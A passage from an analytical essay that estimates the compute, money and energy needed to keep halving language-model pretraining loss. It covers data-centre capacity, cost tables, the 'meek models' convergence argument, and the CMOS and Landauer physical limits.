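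To keep compute growing fourfold a year after that point, spending would have to grow 2.7-fold a year, even with chips improving 1.49-fold a year. Investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. If it reached $1 trillion in 2027 and then grew 2.7-fold a year, it would pass $50 trillion in 2031, around half of current world output. Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI began to speed up the whole economy dramatically. Without that speed-up, it still does not expect progress to stop abruptly, because even flat spending would add chips for years and the chips would keep improving.

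### A ceiling for the next few years

The largest known AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI, the successor of xAI. Epoch AI puts its computing power at 1.5 million H100s. One H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and training typically achieves around 40% of that. Nine months is 2.4 × 10^7 seconds, so the most that the site could put into one run is

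1.5 × 10^6 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 2.4 × 10^7 ≈ 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP.

That is 14 times the compute of the 10^27 FLOP run. Under the corrected law, it would shrink the gap from 0.042 to 0.026 nats per token, about two thirds of a halving. Target A, a full halving, would take 3.5 times that compute.

An H100 computes about twice as fast in 8-bit format as in 16-bit. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. If Meta then used the whole site for nothing else for nine months, it would fall just short of target A at 16 bits and just exceed it at 8 bits.

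Developers can also spread a run over several sites. One detailed forum projection estimates that a single run could use 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028 and 10^29 FLOP in 2030. It is based on the power and chip generations that a leading company could have, and assumes that about a quarter to a third of that capacity goes to one run lasting three months. The table compares this projection with simple extrapolations from 10^27 FLOP in 2026. The last two columns show the number of halvings if methods don't improve.

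| Budget | FLOP | Halvings, γ = 0.178 | Halvings, γ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, nine months, 16-bit | 1.4 × 10^28 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Colossus 2, nine months, 8-bit | 2.8 × 10^28 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Hyperion, nine months, 8-bit | 6.9 × 10^28 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Forum projection for 2028 | 2 × 10^28 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Forum projection for 2030 | 10^29 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 2030, growth of 2.5 times a year | 3.9 × 10^28 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
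| 2030, growth of 5 times a year | 6.3 × 10^29 | 1.7 | 0.9 |

Physical compute alone will probably provide about one halving by 2030, and fewer than two even if the fivefold trend holds. If efficiency triples each year, it would add another 1.1 halvings over those four years. Together with the forum projection, that would leave about a fifth of the original gap, which is twice target B. If γ is 0.10, the same growth in compute and efficiency would leave about two fifths.

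### What each halving costs in money

At 40% utilization, one H100 performs 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so a run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 700 million H100-hours. At $2 an hour, the run would cost $1.4 billion.

OpenAI's accounts offer a check on the hourly rate. The company reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while its fleet grew from the equivalent of 386,000 H100s to 1.74 million. If the fleet grew at a constant percentage rate, it averaged about 900,000 H100s, which comes to 7.9 billion H100-hours over the year at $2.03 each. Construction costs imply a similar rate. According to Epoch AI, the Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, cost $35 billion and has the computing power of 700,000 H100s. Spread over four years of continuous use, that is $1.43 per H100-hour before electricity, staff and interest. But rental prices rose by around 30% in 2026,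 so a buyer without a long contract might pay closer to $2.60, which would bring the cost of the run to $1.8 billion.

The next table multiplies $1.4 billion by 49 for each halving. The middle columns lower these costs by assuming that performance per dollar continues to grow by a factor of 1.49 each year. The last column also assumes that methods become three times as efficient each year.

| Halvings below the 10^27 FLOP run | Cost in 2026 | Cost in 2031, cheaper chips | Cost in 2036, cheaper chips | Cost in 2031, cheaper chips and better methods |
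|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (target A) | $69 billion | $9 billion | $1.3 billion | $40 million |
| 2 | $3.3 trillion | $460 billion | $62 billion | $1.9 billion |
| 3 | $160 trillion | $22 trillion | $3 trillion | $91 billion |
| 4 | $8,000 trillion | $1,100 trillion | $150 trillion | $4.5 trillion |

The first halving would be expensive but conceivable at today's prices. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on compute for all purposes in 2026. The second halving would cost more than three times the world's yearly investment in AI chips and data centres. The third would cost more than the world's annual output, roughly $110 trillion. Target B takes 3.3 halvings, so it would cost even more.

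Cheaper chips give a developer with a constant budget one halving per decade, because the price of computing falls 1.49-fold a year and takes almost ten years to fall by the required factor of 49. Better methods would help far more if they kept improving threefold a year. They would cut the cost of the third halving to $91 billion by 2031, close to what the first costs now. If they improved only 1.9-fold a year, the third halving would still cost about $900 billion in 2031.

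These prices also hold only if enough chips exist. Completing the second halving within nine months would take the equivalent of about 250 million H100s, about twelve times the number sold by the end of 2025, and an order that large would drive up the price. The costs are much higher with the lower exponent, γ = 0.10. In 2026, the first halving costs $1.4 trillion and the second about $1,500 trillion.

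Spending has nevertheless been growing quickly. If the cost of the largest run keeps growing 3.5-fold a year, it will pass $69 billion in about three years, $3.3 trillion in about six and present world output in about nine. Companies are already near the limit of what they can pay out of income. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. They can borrow to extend the trend, but lenders will want to know what another halving is worth.

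### Who would pay for the next halving

A developer that spends 49 times as much as a rival has half the rival's gap, and the difference is tiny when both gaps are small. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues from this that large budgets will eventually bring little advantage. It compares a leading developer with a "meek" one, which spends the same small sum on training every year. Both benefit from chips that improve by a factor of 1.4 a year and methods that improve by a factor of 2.8, but the leader also multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. The paper calculates loss from the original Chinchilla fit, with an exponent of 0.155.

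The floor is the same for both and cancels, so the leader's advantage in loss is the difference between two shrinking gaps. It starts at zero, grows while the leader pulls ahead, and then declines as both approach the floor. Setting its derivative to zero gives the time of the peak:

t = ln( ln(g_h·g_a·g_i) / ln(g_h·g_a) ) / (γ·ln g_i),

where g_h, g_a and g_i are the yearly growth factors of hardware, methods and investment. With their numbers, the peak comes after 3.3 years. If both developers begin with $1,000 and 10^20 FLOP, the leader's advantage is then 0.20 nats per token. It falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.012 after twenty, although by then the leader is spending about 10^11 times as much. Even if the leader stopped increasing its spending after five years, the difference in loss would hardly change.

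Gundlach and colleagues' data on real models are mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the gap between the best models overall and the best available for $0.50 to $1 per million tokens has narrowed. But when they grouped models by size instead of price, as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing.

Convergence in nats follows directly from a power law with a floor, so the argument is sound, but it doesn't show how much a small difference in loss matters. Gundlach and colleagues concede that predicting the few tokens that involve arithmetic requires a model to learn the rules of arithmetic, so a model can gain a new skill while its average loss barely improves. They add that in a contest a slightly better player may win most of the time. They also adapt the direct approach to compare two models. When the losses differ by 0.012 nats, an ideal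 judge needs only about 220 tokens, less than a page, to be 95% sure which model predicts human text better.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson revisited the question a year later in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They prove that the leader's advantage always vanishes on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. On a measure without one, and given reasonably steady growth, the advantage vanishes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C. If two budgets grow as a^t and b^t, their logarithms are t·ln a and t·ln b. The ratio of these logarithms is constant, so taking logarithms again gives a constant difference. A measure that grows faster than log log C preserves or widens the lead.

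The number of halvings grows as log C, much faster than log log C. In the earlier example, the leader gains 0.28 halvings a year on the meek developer and keeps them. After ten years the two models' losses differ by only 0.09 nats, but the leader's remaining reducible loss is a seventh of the meek developer's.

How much halving the gap matters depends on what the model is used for. Fogelson and colleagues consider a task made up of independent steps, each with a small probability ε of failing. The longest task that succeeds half the time has about 0.69/ε steps, which is 69 steps at a 1% failure rate and 138 at 0.5%. If ε shrinks in proportion to the gap, every halving doubles the length of task that a user can delegate. An engineer who checks short pieces of code would soon stop noticing the improvement, but one who wants to delegate ever longer projects would keep paying for it. In chess,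 the cheap model has caught up for practical purposes, since an ordinary smartphone can beat the world champion.

The weak point is the assumption that errors shrink along with the gap. A model with a low average loss can still make rare serious errors, and developers have used reinforcement learning to make models much more reliable with almost no change in loss. Customers who want models to do longer tasks may therefore have a cheaper option than a 49-fold increase in pretraining. Small reductions in loss could still be very valuable, but before spending $69 billion on one, a company would want evidence that it couldn't get the same reliability for less. Fogelson and colleagues accept that compute will keep growing exponentially only as long as revenue grows with it, as it has so far.

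### Energy and the limits of physics

Energy limits the available compute, regardless of budget. The New Carlisle site draws about 1.1 gigawatts, or 1,570 watts per H100-equivalent, including cooling and other equipment. At 40% utilization, it performs 2.5 × 10^11 FLOP per joule. The 10^27 FLOP run therefore takes about 1.1 terawatt-hours, which at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost around $90 million, a small part of the run's total cost.

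The world generates roughly 30,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. At present efficiency, the first halving would take 54 terawatt-hours, or 0.2% of that. The second would take about 9%, and the third more than four times a year's world supply. Unless chips or methods improve, both energy and money would run out between the second and third halving.

Chips can become a good deal more energy-efficient before they reach physical limits. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how much more efficient CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all current processors, can become. The estimate starts from Landauer's principle, which states that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. To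 switch reliably, a transistor needs some ten to a hundred times as much, because otherwise random thermal motion would flip it too often. The paper allows between 3 × 10^−20 and 10^−18 joules per switch and assumes that one operation on 4-bit numbers switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors.

Wires also use energy, because each signal that crosses the chip has to charge the wire it travels along. The energy needed depends on the wire's length, its capacitance per centimetre and the square of the voltage. Capacitance per centimetre has barely fallen in the past one or two decades, so wires probably account for most of the power that switching now consumes. Ho and colleagues add leakage, the current that transistors let through even when idle, and estimate a limit of about 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule, aiming for accuracy within a factor of ten.

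The limit on energy efficiency is about 200 times better than the chips of 2023. Efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years, and at that pace a 200-fold gain would take about two decades. The limit is nearly 20,000 times the New Carlisle figure, but most of the difference beyond the factor of 200 arises because the limit applies to 4-bit arithmetic on a chip in constant use, while the New Carlisle figure is for 16-bit arithmetic and includes idle time and cooling. Nobody has shown that developers could train a model near target C in 4-bit arithmetic, so the limit is generous.

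Chips at the CMOS limit, running on all the world's electricity, could perform 5 × 10^35 operations in a year. That is more than a thousand times what target B requires under the corrected law, so physics does not rule out target B. Target C requires 6.7 × 10^43 FLOP, which would take those chips 130 million years.

Sunlight delivers 1.7 × 10^17 watts to the top of the Earth's atmosphere, or 5.5 × 10^24 joules a year, about 50,000 times the world's annual electricity. If chips at the CMOS limit could use all of that energy, target C would still take 2,600 years. At the Landauer limit, with only 30 bit erasures per operation, a year of sunlight would allow 6.4 × 10^43 operations, almost exactly enough for target C. The agreement is a coincidence and depends heavily on γ. At the Landauer limit, target C would take about 380 years of sunlight with the original Chinchilla exponent, and roughly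 a thousand times the age of the universe with γ = 0.10.

Landauer's principle applies only to operations that destroy information. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run each step backwards, could in principle use less energy. The limit is also lower for a colder computer. Ho and colleagues leave out reversible designs because they would require a fundamental redesign of CMOS hardware, so the Landauer figure is a limit for ordinary computers. Target C remains far beyond anything engineers know how to build.

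### Budgets against the three targets

The table compares these budgets with the three targets under the corrected law. "Reached" means the budget is enough with 2026 methods. Otherwise, the cell gives the factor by which the budget falls short and, in brackets, how many years it would take to make up the difference if efficiency tripled every year. If efficiency grew only 1.9-fold a year, making up the difference would take 1.7 times as long.

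| Budget for one run | FLOP | Target A (one half) | Target B (one tenth) | Target C (one thousandth) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 for nine months, 16-bit | 1.4 × 10^28 | 3.5 (1 year) | 10^4.5 (9 years) | 10^15.7 (33 years) |
| Forum projection for 2030 | 10^29 | Reached | 10^3.6 (8 years) | 10^14.8 (31 years) |
| 1% of world output at 2026 prices | 8 × 10^29 | Reached | 10^2.7 (6 years) | 10^13.9 (29 years) |
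| A year of world electricity, 2026 data centres | 3 × 10^31 | Reached | 10^1.2 (2 years) | 10^12.4 (26 years) |
| 1% of world output at 2036 chip prices | 4 × 10^31 | Reached | 10^1.0 (2 years) | 10^12.2 (26 years) |
| A year of world electricity, CMOS limit | 5 × 10^35 | Reached | Reached | 10^8.1 (17 years) |
| A year of sunlight, CMOS limit | 3 × 10^40 | Reached | Reached | 10^3.4 (7 years) |
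| A year of sunlight, Landauer limit | 6 × 10^43 | Reached | Reached | Just reached, within rounding |

The waits for target C are the least reliable entries. A wait of 33 years depends on methods becoming almost 10^16 times as efficient as in 2026, but the estimates of threefold growth come from about a decade of data. Planned data centres could reach target A under the more favourable exponents, while target B needs large gains in both hardware and methods. With γ = 0.10, the compute needed for the three targets rises to 10^30, 10^37 and 10^57 FLOP. At 2026 prices, 1% of world output would then buy slightly too little compute even for target A, and a year of the world's electricity at the CMOS limit would no longer be enough for target B.

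Under the corrected law, the runs would also need about 335 trillion tokens of fresh text for target A, 27 quadrillion for target B and 8 × 10^21 for target C.
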